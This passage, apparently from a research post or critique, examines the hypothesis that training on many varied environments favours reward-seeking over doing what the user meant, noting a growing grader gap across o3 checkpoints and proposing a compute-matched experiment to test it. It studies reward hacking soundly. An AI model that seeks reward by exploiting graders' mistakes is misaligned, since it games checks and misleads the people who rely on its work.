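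The post warns against taking the details too seriously. For instance, it assumes that every attempt either seeks reward or doesn't, and that practising local tricks never makes a reward-seeking attempt better. One reader objected that arithmetic carries over between environments without being reward-seeking. Doing what the user meant should also carry over wherever graders reward it. Varied environments alone therefore don't favour reward-seeking over doing what the user meant. Reward-seeking needs another advantage, such as graders that sometimes reward the wrong thing.

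The growing grader gap in o3 fits the hypothesis about varied training but doesn't test it, because the checkpoints differed in how much training they had received, and the researchers did not vary the mix of environments separately. A direct test would train two copies of a model using the same amount of computation, one on a few environments and the other on many, and compare their grader gaps. Repeating the test with more accurate graders would show whether the gap grows because of the variety or the graders' mistakes.
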